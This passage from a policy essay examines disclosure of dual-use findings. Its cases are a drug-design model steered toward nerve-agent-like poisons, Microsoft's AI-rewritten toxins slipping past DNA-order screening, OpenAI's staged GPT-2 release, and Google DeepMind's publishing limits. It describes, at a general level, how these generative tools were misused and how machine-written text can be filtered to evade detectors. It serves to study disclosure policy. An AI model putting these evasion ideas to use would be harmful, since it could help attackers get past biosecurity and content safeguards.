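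For flaws like these, it makes sense to publish the warning before the technical details. Radboud announced the travel card's flaw in March 2008 and withheld the details until October. Buyers could ask for a better card at once, while NXP had time to prepare its customers. A longer fixed embargo might be reasonable for a car if the company uses it to change new models and tells existing owners what they can do. People who can't afford a new lock or car remain exposed after the embargo ends, and a firmer deadline doesn't help them unless someone else pays for the replacement.

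## Two companies that found chemical and biological hazards with AI

Two companies found hazards themselves while testing what AI could do in chemistry and biology, and they chose to publish, whereas Volkswagen had gone to court over a flaw that outsiders found in its cars. In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm, showed that software for designing medicines could also propose poisons. In 2023 Microsoft discovered that AI tools could disguise dangerous proteins so that DNA manufacturers would not detect them. Both companies published a warning but withheld the details that would most help an attacker, something the journals had failed to arrange for the bird-flu papers.

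### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for new drugs using machine learning software that generates molecules and predicts how effective and how toxic each might be, normally so that chemists can avoid the toxic ones. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to a conference on how new technology might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. While preparing their talk, the company's scientists tried making the software select for toxic molecules instead. They had worked in the field for years without thinking about this kind of misuse.

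In less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, although the scientists had not trained the software on those agents. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents, but nobody made any of them.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2022. They had already presented it to the arms-control and science experts at the Swiss conference. Two of the four authors, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, came from outside the company. Lentzos studies the control of biological weapons at King's College London, and Invernizzi worked at the Spiez Laboratory. The paper gave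 the general idea and the numbers but not the structures of the new molecules. It also suggested that developers offer such models through an online interface, where they can control who uses them.

In Bostrom's terms, the authors published an idea hazard and withheld a data hazard. A specialist could probably have thought of the idea easily, since software that predicts toxicity in order to avoid it can also be used to look for it. Publishing the idea therefore gave specialists little, and it alerted other drug designers who had been as unaware of the risk as the authors.

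Critics objected that a list of molecules is far from a weapon. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the team had not checked whether a chemist could make the new compounds. An attacker would still need materials, skill and a way to use the result without being poisoned. Derek Lowe, a drug chemist who writes a blog hosted by *Science*, added that an attacker would find it much easier to choose a nerve agent that already exists. The team had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that hundreds of companies make molecules to order and are poorly regulated. But it had no evidence that any of them would have filled an order for these compounds. The experiment is better evidence that a company can overlook how its own software could be misused than that chemical attacks have become easier.

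### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers check who the customer is and compare the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. Their trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has more than 40 members in ten countries. This screening relies on resemblance to sequences found in nature, but AI tools can design a protein that has a different sequence and should still fold into the same shape as a natural one.

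In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, whether freely available tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that DNA manufacturers' screening would miss it. They tried this with ricin, entirely in computer simulation. Two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then ran thousands of the variants through their screening software, and the variants passed. A White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

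Microsoft's security staff steered the team towards coordinated disclosure, the process used for software flaws. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz gives the date of the first internal report, and he and his colleagues gave most of the later dates on a Microsoft podcast.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Microsoft finds the gap, and two DNA manufacturers confirm it |
| 27 October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz complete an internal report, then share it privately with a few contacts, including government officials |
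| About July 2024 | The team tells the manufacturers' consortium about the flaw and how to get the patch |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint with many details left out |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper, with much of that information restored |

Wittmann says the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two, but Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says developing and distributing one took ten months. The two figures probably describe different stages. The manufacturers quickly showed that they could catch rewritten ricin, but a patch that recognised only ricin would have had limited use. The team therefore expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the total at more than 75,000 variants, or roughly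 a thousand for each protein.

Before the patch, detection varied widely between screening systems. The researchers worried most about variants predicted to be both realistic and close in shape to the original, and some systems flagged hardly any of these. After the patch, the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The 3% they missed is not a share of all 75,000 variants, many of which probably wouldn't work as toxins. Nobody made the proteins to test the predictions, so some of the sequences that still get through may be harmless, and some variants predicted not to work as toxins may work.

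Some of the paper's authors worked for companies that make or use screening software. They were best placed to write the patch, but they also had a reason to want it to look good, so an independent test would be valuable, and it would need repeating. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, wants a similar study every six months. He pointed out in 2025 that the design tools used in this study were already two years old.

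The patched systems still work mainly by looking for resemblance to natural proteins. Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that worked on the project, thinks this approach won't work for much longer as AI tools get better at designing proteins unlike anything in nature. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, also said that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous remains a major challenge. The patches also make no difference if a manufacturer doesn't screen its orders. Even so, DNA is only one of the things an attacker would need, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* places access to it at the far end of a long chain of events.

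### Twenty-three months of waiting

Almost two years passed between the internal report and the paper in *Science*, about eight times as long as Google's Project Zero gives software vendors to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Writing the first paper took a month, and Wittmann says most of the remaining time was spent deciding what to publish and how.

The delay before July 2024 is easy to defend because the manufacturers were already cooperating and didn't need a public deadline to make them act, although someone else could have found the gap with the free design tools. The team had no agreed date after which it would publish even if a manufacturer refused to patch its system. The next fifteen months are harder to assess. They gave slower manufacturers time to update, but they also kept data from outsiders who might have built better screening.

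Experts gave the team contradictory advice. Some thought the possible harm was so large that nobody should ever share such information, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. Jacob Beal, who works for a company that makes screening software, suggested that during the private stage the team might as well tell anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. This test applies counterfactual possession to individuals. It works for deciding whom to warn about a hazard they could have discovered themselves, but it doesn't show whether they will keep quiet.

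When the team submitted its paper, it left out some sensitive details and explained why. The reviewers reasonably asked for those details, since they couldn't check the result without seeing how the team got it. Their request led the team to design a system of managed access.

### Who can see the withheld material

IBBIS holds the data and code. The team decided what to give it by asking whether making each item public would help an attacker who could already set up the free tools. Anything that made no difference went into the paper. The remaining material falls into three tiers, in order of increasing concern:

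- The rewritten protein sequences.
- The same sequences, with a record of which ones screening caught.
- The software that produced and tested them.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want access to the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

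Alexanian says the aim is to find reasons to exclude people, not to make them prove exceptional merit. An applicant should have a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. Anyone who is refused gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. This partly answers the objection that gatekeepers favour famous universities, though the committee still has to decide which institutions it recognises.

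The material may become less dangerous as screening improves, so the arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify it. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation will take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. Most authors don't think about who will answer requests for their data in twenty years, and couldn't pay for it if they did.

Unlike the bird-flu journals, Microsoft had almost two years, money and a non-profit willing to help. Its problem was also simpler, because the withheld material mattered mainly to people who work on screening. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

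Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the system works in use. A year after the paper appeared, there seems to be no public count of applications, refusals or waiting times, and no report of a leak or of better screening built with the data. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other groups. The idea has also spread from data to tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools, along with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify it. But Jaime Yassif of NTI says a platform to show how this would work in practice has still to be developed. The arrangement for sharing the Microsoft data therefore remains one of the few in operation.

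### RAND's framework, applied to Microsoft

Microsoft's team had to invent much of its procedure along the way. The research organisation RAND has since written a procedure for its own biosecurity centre. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a series of checks that begins before a project starts. The paper has not been peer reviewed by a journal, and it covers hazardous information but not the physical dangers of laboratory work.

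Researchers first fill in a short form with their proposal. They state whether the project might produce hazardous information, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be and what good the same information might do. The form should take under half an hour. A project with no apparent hazard is approved immediately. If the project goes ahead, they complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the halfway point. They fill in both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

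The answers lead to a decision in five steps:

1. Score the questions on likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5.
2. Average the scores for each of the two.
3. Convert the averages into "anchored" scores.
4. Find the matching risk group in a five-by-five grid.
5. Look up the action for that group.

At low risk, the researchers publish freely. At intermediate risk (for example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2), they publish the results without hazardous content such as methods or sensitive data. At high risk, they finish the research but share results only with people who need them. At critical risk, they don't do the research. The organisation's leaders make the final decision and can ask a panel of internal and outside experts for advice.

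Microsoft's project would have failed the first quick check, because Horvitz began by asking whether AI could get a toxin past screening. The benefits section would also have been easy to complete, since the manufacturers could not fix a gap they didn't know about. By the time the eight-week form was due, around the end of 2023, the team knew that the gap was real and could be patched.

Nobody has published RAND scores for this case, but the team's behaviour matches two of the framework's actions. Until July 2024 the team treated the finding as high risk and told only people who could help. In October 2025 it treated the finding as intermediate risk and published without the sensitive data and code. The risk level changed mostly because the patch made misuse less likely to succeed. Filling in the forms again at the end of the project would record this change. However, the list of standard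 actions doesn't include publishing after a fix, which was the most important part of Microsoft's plan. Atanda and colleagues call the list only a starting point.

The scoring is weakest for this type of hazard. An engineered toxin is an unlikely threat with potentially grave consequences, and Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same band. If the harm is equal, the expected damage differs a hundredfold. They recommend separate calculations for such cases, but these still require an estimate of the probability, and the evidence for making one is poor. Their example of attackers learning from journals is al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which the group's deputy leader started after reading Western biomedical publications. The group built a basic laboratory but never carried out an anthrax attack.

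Still, the first form might have helped Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose scientists thought about misuse only because a Swiss laboratory happened to invite them to a conference. Half an hour per project is little time to spend routinely asking whether the work could be misused. But the form depends on researchers recognising a hazard, and these scientists had gone years without noticing one.

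### Why disclosure cost the companies little

Microsoft disclosed a flaw in other organisations' screening systems. Merck risked losing Vioxx sales if it reported the heart attacks clearly, and Volkswagen faced the cost of replacing keys and parts. Microsoft had no comparable product to recall. The affected manufacturers had something to lose, but they received a patch before the public heard about the problem. Although they competed fiercely, they could fix it together because they all had the same weakness.

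Both companies could also keep their most dangerous material private without giving up a profitable product. A list of rewritten toxins has little commercial value, and so does a list of 40,000 poisons to a company that sells drug discovery services.

Microsoft had a reason to avoid a public scare, which could have led to restrictions on protein-design models. It develops such models itself, as Microsoft's *Can AI learn the language of biology to reimagine medicine* describes, and one of the models in the ricin test was its own. Wittmann said that providing a solution "helps avoid a knee-jerk reaction" against using the models for good. He also prefers safeguards on the wider system to safeguards on individual models, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) presents DNA screening as a critical control point. This approach puts much of the work on DNA manufacturers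 and leaves model developers freer.

The policy may still be right. Alexanian, who doesn't work for Microsoft, also favours checks at the point where a digital design becomes a physical substance, because a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. But Microsoft had both of Swire's motives, security and competition, to disclose, so we can't tell from this case which it would have followed if they had conflicted. A harder test would be a company that found the dangerous capability in the product it was about to sell, or one whose safest course was to withhold research that would have brought it customers.

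## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. GPT-2 could continue almost any text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce false or abusive writing in bulk. AI researchers normally shared their trained models, and many objected. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so it lost no revenue by waiting. Over the next nine months it released GPT-2 in four steps, while others built copies.

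### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It often did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

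OpenAI listed four likely misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It published a technical paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

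In May it adopted a staged release and began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the new public version | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and text-generating code |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release and a legal agreement for sharing models |
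| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

### What OpenAI measured between releases

In May OpenAI listed the factors it was weighing, including how easily people could generate coherent text, how soon others would publish similar models, and any signs of misuse. It set no threshold for any of them.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as a propagandist might, so the result doesn't apply to text published without human selection. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it reported them in the same announcement as the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

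The Cornell team also had people rate the credibility of the text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Comparing a model with the previous one is a sensible way to estimate how much danger one more release adds. But a developer who makes only that comparison could end up releasing a very dangerous model after a series of small increases.

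OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the text from the largest model, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that classified about 95% of each kind correctly would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 human-written posts. About 84% of the flagged posts would then be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. At that accuracy, about 9% of the flagged posts would be human-written.

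The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model, but these findings did not change it.

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had already released. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It could not have observed much of how people used the model, since they downloaded it and ran it on their own computers, and it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

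### The copies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. He estimated that the computing needed to copy GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and he expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of the first to try to copy GPT-2. Google gave him the computing time through a research programme without asking for formal qualifications. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Addendum*, he reported that his copy performed "significantly worse" than the original. It was apparently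 weaker than even the small version OpenAI had released. After reading the objections and talking to people at OpenAI, he kept it private. He called this a mostly symbolic act of cooperation, because he thought someone would eventually succeed in copying such a model.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did succeed. In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, they published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the copy matched the original fairly closely on most of the datasets tested. The students had no earlier experience with language models. Training took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about details, without success. OpenAI, meanwhile, was struggling to work out whom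 to approach at other organisations about unreleased models.

The students also rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had done, and published the result. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were downloading this dataset almost 500,000 times a month by 2023. An assessment limited to misuse would leave out this large benefit to research.

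The students adapted their code from Grover, a model that a University of Washington team had built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team published Grover's code and smaller versions, gave the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied, and then made that version public in September. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the model wrote too poorly to do significant damage. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so he thought a serious adversary could afford something better. He also argued that researchers needed the model itself to build defences. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%.

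### Whom the delay could stop

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown copy as evidence that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. This is surely true of a government or a well-funded disinformation campaign, for which $50,000 is a small expense. Howard considered a foreign power the most likely attacker, and OpenAI's delay could hardly have stopped one. Counterfactual possession was high for these attackers, at least once OpenAI had published its paper and they knew what to build.

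But someone who wanted to post fake reviews or harass a neighbour might not have been able to pay to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a trained model is most useful to such people, and until August they could download only the smaller versions. Leahy's failure also suggests that following OpenAI's paper wasn't enough to build a good copy, and both he and the Brown students depended on free computing from Google. A spammer might have got free computing too, since Google asked Leahy few questions, but few spammers would have spent 200 hours on it.

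The Brown students showed that copying GPT-2 was feasible, then published their copy, making it available to everyone who couldn't have made one. They could have shown feasibility with test scores and sample text, so their reason for publishing the model itself had to be its value for detection. After that, OpenAI can't have kept much from anyone by withholding its own model for another two months or so.

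The cost of copying a model also falls quickly. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *28th May 2024*). Withholding a model can delay access for people with little money, but usually not for long.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers called the delay a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The critics had some evidence, since OpenAI had shown journalists its best model but given researchers who worked on disinformation only a weaker one, according to The Gradient. The warning attracted attention, and The Next Web still referred to it in a November headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

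OpenAI's defenders could answer that the delay was practice for stronger models. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment from the start. By November other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 offered little protection, but OpenAI still completed its plan, in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". OpenAI may have wanted both to attract publicity and to be cautious, and the staged release served both aims.

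No disaster followed the full release, which could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The best evidence comes from the 774-million-parameter version, which had been public since August without any known wave of misuse, even though readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. This suggests the model was fairly harmless, though OpenAI's monitoring could easily have missed a few thousand fake reviews. The delay probably prevented little harm, since it could have done so only if casual attackers needed the largest version and would have used it in those months.

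The staged release was more useful as practice for later releases. It produced research on detection, bias and extremist propaganda, along with a sharing agreement that other laboratories could reuse. Hugging Face, which develops language software, and the Grover team temporarily withheld their own largest models. But OpenAI went ahead with the release at every stage, so it never had to show that it would stop after a bad result. Being willing to stop matters more for a stronger model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users in 2026.

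Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

### Arguments borrowed from software security

OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the software security term for telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Howard compared releasing the model without warning to publishing a zero-day vulnerability, though he said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

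OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a vulnerability. Zellers compared Grover to threat modelling, in which security researchers study the attacks an adversary might use. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by saying that these models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous but that this was a reason for openness, as in security research.

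A software vendor can use the delay to write a patch, but a patch can't fix readers' trust in written text. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar weakness that thieves exploited when they used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on recognizing voices because it usually works, and they would lose a lot if they stopped. Similarly, readers who learn to distrust everything they read will also reject true reports.

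The comparison with software therefore fails for both sides. OpenAI could delay publication, but it had no patch to wait for and so no clear point at which to end the delay. Gokaslan's month is often long enough to patch software, but that reason didn't justify a delay of either one month or nine for GPT-2. Socher's argument depends on the study of an attack leading to a good defence, which is common in software but much less certain for persuasion.

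A detector for machine-written text was the closest equivalent to a software patch, and the case for releasing Grover depended heavily on it. But an attacker who has the detector can discard every article it catches and publish the rest. When the Grover team tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own detector would help people evade it. Large social media companies, which would have to run such detectors, employed AI researchers who could build them without a public release, so smaller websites and academics gained more from publication.

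### Attempts to set rules for the field

OpenAI chose its own partners for the private tests, and a partner that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

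OpenAI also worked with Partnership on AI on publication norms for the whole field. In 2021, Partnership on AI published the resulting recommendations, which called for researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, research managers to consider those harms earlier in a project, and conferences to review risks separately from technical quality. Zellers had suggested a stronger measure in 2019, that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether its authors should release the trained model.

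The large conferences settled for asking researchers to disclose the potential impact of their work. NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with checklist questions in 2021. In 2025 the checklist still asked about harmful uses and about safeguards for releasing high-risk models, but authors could answer "no" if they explained why. ICML required an impact statement in 2025 and supplied a stock sentence for authors who thought nothing needed highlighting.

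Authors can follow rules like these without changing what they release. In the papers on AI cyberattack agents described earlier, authors acknowledged dual-use risk far more often than they reported a specific countermeasure. This evidence comes from one narrow field, but it suggests that researchers find it easier to mention a risk than to reduce it.

Conference review also tends to come late. By the time NeurIPS accepted the Grover paper in September 2019, the code and the smaller models had been public for months. Review would not have affected GPT-2's release, because OpenAI published the paper and models itself.

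## Google DeepMind's limits on publishing

GPT-2 was a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most earlier language models read a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer takes in a whole passage at once and learns how the words relate to each other. Google published the design for anyone to use, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT with it. Google was late to profit from the idea, as Sherwood News reported in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. When ChatGPT became a success in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

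The following year Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. DeepMind had become known for its published science. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, also had to help Google catch up with OpenAI by improving Gemini, Google's family of AI models. That gave managers a new reason to keep research from competitors.

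### What scientists told the Financial Times

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some "strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo. Authors also needed several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One current researcher thought the laboratory was unlikely to release something like the transformer paper today.

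Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, it also blocked one on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it did not want to appear hostile. An anonymous scientist called being unable to publish "a career killer".

Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The most detailed version of its reply is in *Shifting Tides*, a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us. The company said that the new process let researchers know early which work they could publish, which avoided wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. It also said it followed responsible disclosure for security flaws.

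Responsible disclosure would explain a delay to the ChatGPT paper, but not a permanent block. Google's own Project Zero publishes flaws in competitors' software once its deadline passes, even if that looks hostile. Google DeepMind had also allowed a similar paper in 2023, when researchers from the company and several universities published a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, as 404 Media reported. The university co-authors may have made that paper harder to block. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told OpenAI about the weaknesses described in the blocked paper. If OpenAI was told and fixed them, ChatGPT's users lost little, but other companies with similar models had no chance to check their own.

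All these details come from one newspaper's anonymous sources, and scientists whose papers were blocked may resent the rules. Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it separately. The general shift toward less openness is not in dispute, though. Demis Hassabis, who led the laboratory until August 2026, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable.

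### Carlini's resignation note

One former researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already complained under his own name. Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, left DeepMind for its competitor Anthropic in March 2025, about four weeks before the *Financial Times* story. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined Google Brain in 2018. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

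To outsiders he seemed to be publishing normally, but he said he had managed it only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". The company's hundreds of papers a year are therefore less reassuring, because the total includes papers that a well-known researcher pushed through but not those that a junior colleague gave up on.

Carlini wanted security research to be open by default. He also wanted papers free of publicity language and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which suggests that the disagreement was partly about wording. Softened wording is harder to detect than an embargo, because the paper appears on time and readers never see the stronger version.

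He left out the details that would show what the reviewers were protecting. He didn't mention an embargo, name a rejected paper or say what reasons anyone gave him. He had sent his colleagues a longer version, and he saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing the specifics. His account is therefore good evidence that approval became harder for security research, but it doesn't establish that the motive was commercial. He was also leaving for a competitor that had given him assurances about his work, and he admitted that another recruit might not get the same assurances.

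Carlini accepted that a company might keep secret its methods for training the best models, as he understood Anthropic to do. But he thought safety should not be a competitive advantage, because every developer needs it and nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

### One approval process, three kinds of finding

Google DeepMind's reviewers have to judge trade secrets, misuse-enabling findings and adverse findings, and the same delay has a different effect on each.

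A cheaper way to train Gemini is a trade secret. Delaying its publication by six months gives Google a valuable head start when companies replace their leading models within a year, but the delay hurts competitors and academics who would have built on the method. Some people would welcome slower progress. Hassabis named the decline of open research as one of the things holding AI back, and said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

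A method for attacking a chatbot enables misuse, so a short delay can protect users if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw. But the length of a six-month embargo doesn't depend on how long the fix takes. Six months is too long if the developer repairs the chatbot in two weeks, and it may be too short if the weakness affects every model of that type. Blocking the paper to avoid offending a competitor improves security only if the flaw can't be fixed and attackers are unlikely to find it.

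Suppose instead that a researcher discovers that Gemini often gives dangerous medical advice. Delaying this adverse finding by six months would leave users relying on the advice. By the time the paper appeared, Google might have replaced the model and could truthfully call the result out of date. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 before the end of the year.

The public accounts contain no example as serious as this. The blocked comparison apparently concerned how capable Gemini was, and a less capable model is not necessarily less safe. The evidence that Google DeepMind hid a danger is therefore much weaker than the evidence against Merck, which left heart attacks out of a published trial. But the people who reportedly stopped an embarrassing paper about Gemini would presumably also review a paper about a real danger, and they would have an even stronger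 reason to stop it.

Outsiders can't tell which kind of finding a withheld paper contained, or even that a paper was withheld. Verdict reported that in 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits and risks of their systems. Turner and his colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials because companies had to register them with the FDA. AI developers don't have to register their experiments anywhere, so only Google could say how many papers its reviewers refused and why. Google's review rules do not seem to be public either.

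### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers can disclose dangers in system cards as well as research papers. A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. Google calls this a model card. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it advertised that the model beat its competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins". On 9 April the business magazine Fortune reported that the card was still missing. Google published a six-page version about three weeks after the release, and a longer report in late June.

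Google had promised to publish such information. In 2023 it and other companies told the White House they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". At a summit in Seoul the following year, it joined others in promising to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations had taken part in the testing.

Whether Google broke these promises depends on how one reads them. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes an argument that the White House commitment did not require a report on the day of release. Google had also called the model a "preview", and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version. But the public could already use the preview, so if the model had been dangerous, it could have done harm from the first day.

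In August 2025 PauseAI, an activist group, published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they also complained that the short card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google had refused to confirm whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. A spokesperson answered that Google was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers checked its models, adding that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The spokesperson implied that the institute had tested the model, but did not say what it had found.

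The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name every outside tester. The definition of deployment may matter most, because without it a company can delay the report by extending the preview. A fixed timetable would work like Project Zero's deadline, since everyone could see when a report was late.

The critics objected that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangers, though they did not claim to have found any themselves. Around the same time, Google warned that within months Gemini could become capable enough at cyberattacks to pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. The delay may have had nothing to do with the rules on research papers, since a company in a hurry to release a model can leave the paperwork until later.

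### OpenAI's GPT-4 report and the transparency scores

Other developers were also publishing less. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI systems did better on many tests.

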